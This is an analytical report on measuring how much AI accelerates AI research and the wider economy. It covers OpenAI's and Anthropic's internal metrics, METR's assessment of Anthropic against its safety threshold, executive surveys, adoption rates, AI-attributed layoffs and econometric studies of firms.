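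OpenAI itself cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with its metrics, that the least automatable tasks will become the bottlenecks, and that computing power may become a tighter limit. It still considers the data consistent with a broad impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". That is a reasonable reading, but the report contains no estimate of the size of the acceleration.

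OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these numbers. It repeated the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay arguing that more capable models expand what customers can afford to do. Chan and colleagues mention that a developer could instead understate automation for fear of government intervention. They recommend that independent organisations check the figures or collect the data themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic, the subject of the next section, is the closest anyone has come to doing this.

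## The Anthropic case: from lines of code to the pace of research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day as they had in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. (Merging means adding finished code to the company's shared codebase.) Estimating the pace of research from that figure takes several steps, most of which lower the estimate. METR's assessment of the company started instead with how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

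### Eight times as much code

Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and by the last quarter of that year it was 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level. It rose to 5.8 times that level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

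Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines of code measures quantity, not quality. The company adds that it does not reward people for writing more lines.

In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers wrote more lines of code per task when they could use AI, but took 19% longer to finish. METR thinks AI was probably more helpful to such developers by early 2026, but the trial is still a good reason not to assume that more code means faster progress.

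Nobody would have written some of the new code without AI, so valuing that code by the time a person would have needed to write it overstates its worth. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

### Kwa's model

Kwa (2026), a note by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, estimates what eight times as much code implies about researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. That is better than having twice as many researchers, who would need to coordinate. Kwa stresses that the assumptions are personal and that others at METR disagree with them.

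The model starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function, the same kind of equation that economists used to estimate the returns on computers:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Other work includes thinking, writing and running experiments. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves other work unchanged, then

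researcher uplift = M^β

With half of research time spent on coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The assumption that coding took half of researchers' time before AI is rough. It is about the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. The same eightfold rise would give an uplift of only 1.9 if coding took 30% of their time, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

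Averages can also mislead. Anthropic writes of the "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is total code divided by the number of people who wrote merged code in the previous twelve months. If one contributor in ten now merged 71 times as much code and the other nine had not changed, the average would still be eight times the old level. Applying the square root to each person separately would give an average uplift of about 1.7. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how evenly the increase is spread.

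### Complements and substitutes

A Cobb-Douglas function allows some trade-off between coding and other work, but the real trade-off might be easier or harder. Coding and other work might be complements, like left and right shoes, so that more code is of little use without more of everything else. They might also be substitutes, like butter and margarine. Kwa tests both possibilities with a more general equation:

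research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ, called the elasticity of substitution, is low for complements and high for substitutes. At σ = 1 the equation reduces to Cobb-Douglas. If researchers divide their time as well as they can, and AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, then

uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

Outsiders cannot observe g, but they know total code rose eightfold, so Kwa solves for the g that would produce this rise.

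| σ | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because the two unknowns offset each other. If coding and other work are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, so total code could have risen eightfold only if AI made each hour of coding vastly more productive. At σ = 0.5, researchers gain mostly by spending 83% of their time on other work instead of 50%. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller gain per hour explains the same rise. At σ = 2, they spend 1.66 times as long on coding and write 4.8 times as much code per hour, which together produce the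 eightfold rise, but they give up most of their other work.

This stability is partly luck. The effect of σ nearly cancels out when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), which is close to the factor of eight used here. If output rose to 20 times the old level, the uplift would be 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2, so the method would be less informative when the stakes were higher.

Kwa also concludes from the eightfold rise that coding and other research work are not perfect complements. If they were, researchers who spent half their time coding would have no use for more than twice as much code, because even instantaneous coding would only let them double their other work. But the same figures could also mean that the bottlenecks are strict and Anthropic's researchers are producing a lot of code they do not need. The model cannot settle this, because it assumes that researchers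 spend their time sensibly. Kwa concedes that this assumption is somewhat dubious, partly because writing code with AI is fun.

### How much of the code counts

AI probably speeds up routine code more than the critical code an experiment depends on. Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 in a version of the model that allows for this.

A bigger correction is for wordiness, since AI may use more lines to do the same job. The best available evidence is from METR's 2025 trial, where the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines with it. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives an adjusted increase in code of 4.4 times, and the square root of that gives an uplift of 2.1. The trial was small and used much older models, so the wordiness factor could be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57. That range alone would put the uplift between 1.8 and 2.6.

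Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, suggested a larger discount. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also doubted that any single metric could show what was happening at this stage.

Kwa reasonably argues that wordiness explains little of the rise in Anthropic's code output from 2.5 to 8 times the old level. AI was already writing most of the code when output stood at 2.5 times, and the newer models do not seem much wordier. Low-value code is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kwa lists examples from METR itself, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. People write more of this kind of code when it takes less effort, so its share of the total could well have grown as output rose.

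Another correction would raise the estimate, because the model leaves out any effect of AI on the half of research that isn't coding. If AI made that half even 1.3 times as productive, the uncorrected uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate, which counts only AI's help with coding, is about 2.5.

### From researchers to research

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and experiments need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

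research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

To isolate AI's contribution, the second term stays at 1. The uncorrected uplift of 2.83 then becomes a research speed-up of 1.77.

| Treatment of the code figure | Code output | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Corrected for wordiness | 4.4 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's discount | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |

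An eightfold rise in the raw count therefore corresponds to research moving 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The exponents are educated guesses, but almost any plausible exponent would give a speedup far smaller than eightfold.

The formula also helps explain why Anthropic reported a much smaller effect on its progress than its code figures might suggest. In April 2026 the company said that AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of about 3.5, which in Kwa's simplest model would require roughly twelve times as much useful code. Kwa thinks this essentially means automating more than 90% of coding. Anthropic's statement was therefore compatible with an uplift above 2.

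Kwa estimates that Anthropic's computing power grows about threefold a year, which multiplies the effective input to research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, even without help from AI. A threshold that counts only AI's contribution would omit this effect, though anyone worried about sudden advances would care about both.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they also saw staff surveys and scores for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's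 internal systems.

Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

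METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

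Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

It is also hard to tell a steeper trend from a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above their predecessors, and the scores of public models alone could mean that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that scores for unreleased models rule this out, and notes that adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But it is still possible that progress both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's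 Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a one-off gain would not recur next year.

### How much of it was AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, the simplest reading of the 80% is that AI added 0.8, so without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

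On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at the company described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic's redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly its training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the reasons for the 80% are also missing. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to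 companies if it criticises redactions, so its published criticism may be milder than it would otherwise be.

### Working backwards from the result

Cotra asks how much AI must be helping researchers if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast. The answer is far higher than Kwa's estimate. Models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because companies train them with more computing power. If each supplied half of past growth, and training computing keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall growth to double:

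0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the improvement in methods, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the uplift must be the square of the improvement, or between 4 and 9. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after months of faster progress Cotra's best guess is about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

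Running the same calculation forwards gives a very different result. If research on methods moved 1.8 times as fast (the highest figure in the table above), overall growth would be 1.4 times the old rate, or about 1.15 times with Rush's discount. METR's central estimate is 1.9.

The gap could have several causes. AI may have helped a great deal with work other than coding, which Kwa's main calculation leaves out. Its help may also have grown between the spring and October, or people may have made important advances without it. METR's estimate could also be too high, since the lower ends of its ranges overlap with the results from the code figure. If METR is about right, though, someone who had carefully corrected the code figure in July would have ended up with too mild a warning, even though the usual complaint about lines of code is that they exaggerate.

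### A threshold at two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets it at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at that rate and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to computing or other inputs.

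Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that it was well below such a level. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report used internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its claim. The survey in particular provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

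In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). A private version of the report was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

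METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. METR suggests that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

That criticism seems right. The confidence interval around METR's own estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available measurement could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. If a company reports only whether it is above or below 2, its reports can change from reassuring to alarming without any real change at the company.

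In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra interpreted METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Including expectations in the rule makes it more useful as an early warning because the company need not wait for proof, but it also makes the timing depend on Anthropic's own forecasts, which outsiders cannot check.

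### What the internal records showed earlier

The capability index summarizes benchmarks, so METR's headline result is weak evidence that company records can replace benchmarks. The index is also limited because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and mostly contain well-specified tasks. The gap Naam found between benchmark extrapolations and real research tasks at OpenAI widened between June and October. Most of the internal records that METR found more persuasive are redacted.

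The code figures allow a rough comparison of timing. The results below come from applying Kwa's simplest formula and Greenblatt's exponent to each quarter's figures, with no correction for verbose or low-value code.

| Quarter | Code per contributor | Implied research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 1.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 1.8 |

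METR dates the faster growth of the index from October 2025, when the first of these quarters began. Code output had been climbing since earlier that year, but the figures do not show that it clearly led the index. Code output rose most sharply in the first quarter of 2026, when staff were already using Mythos Preview. Anthropic published that model's system card in April, so the company's code records reflected the model's effects before outsiders could assess it.

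That lead of at most three months was available only inside Anthropic. Kwa was analysing the code figures by early July, well after Mythos Preview's benchmark scores had become public. Anthropic could have gained the same lead by running benchmarks on the unreleased model as soon as it existed, because the lead came from having access to the model.

Other internal measures improved in the same months. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. In a standard exercise in making training code run faster, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much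 with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Another test came closer to measuring the choice of research direction, which agents at OpenAI hardly did. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked its models what they would do next. Its best model's suggestion beat the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments where people had gone wrong, the improvement over five months is more informative than the percentages themselves, which do not show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers.

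The records showed plenty of early movement, but it was hard to convert into a pace of research. In April, when it already had most of these figures, Anthropic still considered itself well short of a doubling. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment came out.

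Outsiders who relied on company accounts had even less evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's growing share of the total could explain at least part of this increase, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company with sales of $4 billion grows fourfold a year and another with $1 billion grows tenfold, their combined growth rises from 5.2-fold in the first year to 6.3-fold in the second, although neither has sped up.

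Anthropic could make its code figures much more useful without revealing how it trains its models. Kwa points out that the share of time researchers now spend on coding would show whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. A sample of merged code, graded for wordiness and value, would help settle the disagreement with Rush. If Anthropic published both every quarter, outsiders could repeat the calculation without waiting for another evaluator to gain access.

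## What executives report in surveys and layoff notices

Few companies outside the AI industry keep records as detailed as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so economists mostly ask executives at insurers, retailers and manufacturers what AI is doing for their companies.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), economists at Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, surveyed 734 US financial executives around the end of 2025. Most were chief financial officers. The Richmond Fed's May paper is a revision of the same study, which the National Bureau of Economic Research first published in March with a count of 748 responses.

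About 600 of the answers came from a standing panel of roughly 2,500 executives, a response rate of 24%, or 45% of those who had recently been active. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue. Most published averages count every firm equally. For national totals, the economists weight the answers to match the mix of sectors and firm sizes in the US economy, and give larger employers more influence.

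In 2025, 58.5% of the firms spent money on AI, and 85.4% expected to in 2026. Median planned spending for 2026 was only $357 per employee at firms with fewer than 500 staff and $258 at larger ones. If average pay is $70,000, that is about half a cent or less for every dollar of pay, compared with $1.50 at the translation agency in the first section.

### Perceived and implied gains

The survey measured productivity in two ways. Executives estimated directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also estimated how much it had changed revenue and employment, and the economists subtracted one from the other:

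implied growth in revenue per employee = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gain in output per worker | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain in revenue per employee | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Weighting barely changes the implied figures, but they are rough because executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5%", which the economists converted to 3%. If one firm in five picked that band for revenue and nobody reported any other change, the average would be 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues show in the online appendix that at least three quarters of firms had no implied gain in 2025, so the average comes from a minority with noticeable gains.

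The gap between the two rows is surprising. Executives thought AI had hardly changed employment in 2025, so 1.8% more output per worker should have meant about 1.8% more output, but revenue rose by only about a third as much. Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is delay, as in the productivity J-curve. The gain that executives perceived in 2025 is close to the implied gain they expected for 2026 in all four sectors the study compares, which supports this explanation. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up. Surveying them again at the end of 2026 would test whether it did.

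Executives may overestimate the gain from AI because they remember the report it drafted in ten minutes and forget the work it did not speed up. Staff at AI developers also seem to overestimate how much it helps. Another possibility is that competition forced firms to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Even the lower figure depends on an executive's opinion of how much revenue AI brought in, not on company accounts. Outsourcing can also raise it, as it can any revenue-based measure.

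The gains also seem to have come mainly from extra sales. Firms that rated product development as a very important reason for investing in AI had implied growth 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than other investing firms in the same sector. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs did no better than the rest. A rise in revenue per employee at these firms would therefore be a poor indicator of whether AI was replacing labour.

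The executives expected AI to replace some workers in 2026. Their answers imply about 502,000 fewer US jobs (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000), which is less than 0.4% of employment. Large firms expected to shrink slightly and small ones to grow slightly.

### The same questions in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

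US executives in the four-country survey reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years, while those in the Duke and Fed survey reported 0.6% in a single year. This gap is about as large as the effect being measured, even though the surveys took place in the same months and the Atlanta Fed helped run both. Part of the gap may come from the answer scales. The highest band in the four-country survey was anything above 5%, which the economists counted as 7.5%, while the Duke and Fed survey had a separate band for changes above 10%, which counted as 15%. The samples also differ.

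Neither result is close to a transformation. A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than 0.5% a year, while the lowest threshold discussed earlier was TFP growth of about 3% a year.

Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 US employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected it to fall by 1.2%. Executives know more about hiring plans, but they used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, so they may know less about what it can do in their own company.

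### Why adoption can be 18% or 78%

Estimates of the share of businesses that used AI in late 2025 range from under a fifth to more than three quarters.

| Survey | What counts as use | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | producing goods or services, last two weeks | firms | about 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | any business function, last two weeks | firms | 18% |
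| Census Bureau, new question | the same | firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | generative AI at work | workers | 41% |
| Duke and Fed survey | any spending on AI in the past year | firms in the sample | 58.5% |
| Atlanta Fed, US part of the four-country survey | any item on a list of AI technologies | firms, weighted by employment | 78% |

AI adoption looks higher when surveys weight firms by employment, because large firms use AI more and employ most people. If nine shops have five workers each, a factory has 55, and only the factory uses AI, adoption is 10% by firm and 55% by employment. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note). In October 2026, about 41% of firms that size used AI, compared with 24% of firms with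 20 to 49 employees (Census data charted in Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

Allen considers differences in samples and units the main reason for the gap between 18% and 78%. However, weighting by employment instead of by firm closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. Both Census rates in the table come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions and from who answers them. The Atlanta Fed's list includes robotics and making images, so it may remind executives of uses that a single yes-or-no question would not. Senior managers may also feel pressure to say that their company uses AI. In the Census survey, about one in ten respondents did not know.

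A change in a survey's wording can also be mistaken for a surge in AI use. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. The measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In manufacturing, the new rate was more than two and a half times the old one.

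The series has been consistent since then and has risen steadily. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest rate as 25.0%. For early warning, the trend in answers to one unchanged question is much more useful than the level for any question. But this trend only measures how many firms use AI at all, so a business that has used a chatbot once to write a slogan counts as much as one that has automated its accounts department.

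### How well executives forecast

Executives' expectations would be of little use if executives were bad at predicting their own business. In the appendix, Baslandze and colleagues compare the panel's one-year forecasts of sales, selling prices, unit costs and wages with what the same firms later reported, and the two match closely. The comparison uses average answers for 14 sectors in each year from 2022 to 2025, which gives 56 data points per measure. In a separate comparison with national sales, the panel's forecasts missed the strong recovery of 2021 but were reasonably accurate after that.

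This is a good reason to take the panel seriously, but it doesn't validate the AI answers. Averaging by sector cancels out individual mistakes. A company also eventually learns what its sales were, but its invoices don't show how much of those sales AI caused, so an executive who is consistently wrong about AI's contribution may never find out. The panel clearly missed only the year with an unusually sharp turn, which is the kind of event an early-warning system has to catch.

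Forecasts of AI use are easier to check. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and a July 2026 paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared their answers with actual use. Firms at first overestimated how much use would grow, but they now slightly underestimate it. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, and it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% did. In the latest figures, actual use is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted, and 28.2% now expect to be using AI within six months.

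So these plans give about half a year's notice of wider adoption, with an error of a few percentage points, but much less notice of its effects. The same paper found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

A company that announces layoffs and names AI as the reason is also reporting on itself, with more at stake than in a confidential survey. Lichtenberg reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026. The count excludes hiring freezes, jobs that companies never advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave.

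Those omissions could account for most of the effect. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment told Yotzov and colleagues that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If the same share applied to the 502,000 jobs that US executives expected to lose in 2026, about 167,000 would be lost through departures. Employers had blamed AI for 142,393 announced cuts by the end of November, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The two numbers are close, but that may be a coincidence, because the 167,000 estimate combines British and American answers and relies on a job forecast with a wide margin of error.

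Monthly counts of layoffs attributed to AI are too erratic to serve as an early warning. Challenger counted a record 38,579 such cuts in May and only 1,265 in October. In November, employers attributed 28% of their cuts to AI (*November layoffs highest in years, report says*, Inland News Today, 2026), or about 21,000 of the 75,321 total reported in *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Business use of AI rose steadily throughout this period.

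Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Investors traditionally rewarded layoffs that were part of a strategy and punished those caused by falling sales, so a struggling company could benefit from calling its cuts an AI restructuring. That motive may have weakened. Slashdot's *Wall Street Has Stopped Rewarding 'Strategic' Layoffs* summarises a Goldman analysis in which shares fell by an average of 2% after recent layoff announcements, and by more when companies cited restructuring. A company that sells AI can also use its own layoffs to advertise its products.

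Some attributions of layoffs to AI are accurate but misleading. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres can honestly name AI as the cause even if AI does none of their work.

Other companies probably understate AI's role in layoffs, because blaming AI can anger staff, customers and politicians. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found firms have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. In a recession, an employer can truthfully blame the economy for layoffs, even if AI is the reason it never refills the jobs. Layoff notices would then miss AI's effect while the economy is growing and attribute it to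 the recession when the layoffs come.

Which employers name AI is probably more informative than how many cuts they attribute to it. According to Challenger, consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology firms, were citing AI in November and tying it to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. If more industries cited AI over several quarters and their revenue per employee rose, it would be hard to dismiss the pattern as just a change in how companies explain layoffs.

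### Plans, obstacles and missing firms

The main advantage of surveys over accounts is that they record intentions. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected a reduction of 1.4%. No annual report would have revealed that change, which came before most of them had seen any effect from AI.

Surveys can also show why a company is not changing. Among firms in the Duke and Fed survey that had not invested in AI in 2025, 42% thought the technology was too immature, 36% said their workers were not trained for it and 36% worried about privacy. A better model might remove the first obstacle within months, while training a workforce takes longer. A sudden drop in the share of firms calling AI immature would be an early sign that adoption was about to speed up, although it would reflect opinions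 about the technology as well as the technology itself.

Survey answers go out of date quickly. Both executive surveys finished by January 2026, before that year's stronger models came out, and Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat theirs only twice a year. The Census survey runs every two weeks but asks much less about effects. Tabarrok notes that in its latest AI supplement, from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

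The executive surveys would also miss a transformation led by new AI-only firms, because they cover established companies' own use of AI. If an insurer lost a third of its customers to such a firm, its finance chief could still correctly answer that the insurer's use of AI had made no difference.

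## Statistical studies of firms that adopted AI

Executives can only estimate how much AI contributed to their companies' sales, but economists can compare the accounts of companies that adopted AI with those of companies that did not. The two groups usually differed before any of them adopted AI. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) found that, among more than 13,000 listed companies worldwide, adopters were already larger and growing faster. If good managers both adopt AI early and make their companies grow, growth caused by good management will look like an effect of AI in a simple comparison.

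### Separating AI from good management

Suppose a company's sales grew by 6% a year before it adopted AI and by 5% a year afterwards, while a company of the same size, in the same industry and with the same past growth, kept growing by 6% without AI. Comparing the two suggests that AI reduced the adopter's growth by 1 percentage point. This is a better estimate than the 3-point increase from comparing the adopter with the average company without AI, which grew by 2% throughout.

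Economists use matching to compare each company that adopted AI with a similar company that did not. Before-and-after comparisons, like those in the studies of computers, remove differences between companies that stay the same over time. Neither method accounts for other changes that happen at the same time as adoption. If a new chief executive buys AI and freezes hiring in the same month, AI will seem to have caused the freeze.

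An instrumental variable can solve this problem if economists can find a good one. It is a factor that makes some companies more likely to adopt AI but affects their results in no other way. The estimate is then

effect of AI = difference in results / difference in adoption

If the factor raises the share of companies using AI by 10 percentage points and average sales by 1%, and it affects sales only through AI adoption, then AI must have raised sales by about 10% at the companies that adopted because of it. It is impossible to prove that the factor affects sales in no other way, and small violations of this assumption matter a lot. If half of the 1% increase came from something other than AI adoption, the true effect of AI would be 5%.

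The choice of method can change the estimated relation between AI adoption and employment growth. In Rice and Guerrini's data, a simple comparison shows no relation. Matching adopters with similar companies shows that adopters' employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly.

### Hiring AI specialists in the 2010s

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured each company's AI investment by the share of its staff with AI skills. They used 180 million job advertisements to learn which skills employers request alongside machine learning, then searched the résumés of 535 million people for the skills most closely related to AI. The main sample was 1,052 listed US companies outside the technology sector.

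Between 2010 and 2018, sales at the quarter of companies that invested most in AI grew by 31% more than at the others. The gains took two to three years to appear. Before investing in AI, companies had not been growing unusually fast for their industry and location, which makes it less likely that growth led to the investment.

The instrument was based on companies' recruiting ties to universities that happened to be strong in AI research before 2010, when few companies outside the technology sector wanted AI specialists. Companies tend to recruit from the same few universities year after year, so those with ties to these universities later found it easier to hire AI specialists.

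Using only the differences in AI investment that came from these ties, the economists estimated that one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between companies) more AI investment raised sales by 32% and employment by 33% over the eight years. Without the instrument, the estimates were 19.5% and 18.1%, and the gap between the two sets of estimates could be due to chance. One objection is that these universities also produce good programmers of other kinds, but the economists adjusted for the universities' strength in computer science and for top-ten rankings, which answers much of it.

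Sales per worker and total factor productivity did not change. The companies grew by selling more kinds of product, with about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents for each standard deviation of AI investment. Because sales and staff rose together, an analyst who watched only sales per worker would have missed this growth. The gains went to medium-sized and large companies. After adjustment for other differences between companies, the smallest third gained nothing.

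This is fairly strong evidence about the AI of the 2010s, which companies used mostly for prediction, but much weaker evidence about systems that can write, program and answer customers.

### The dip in American factories

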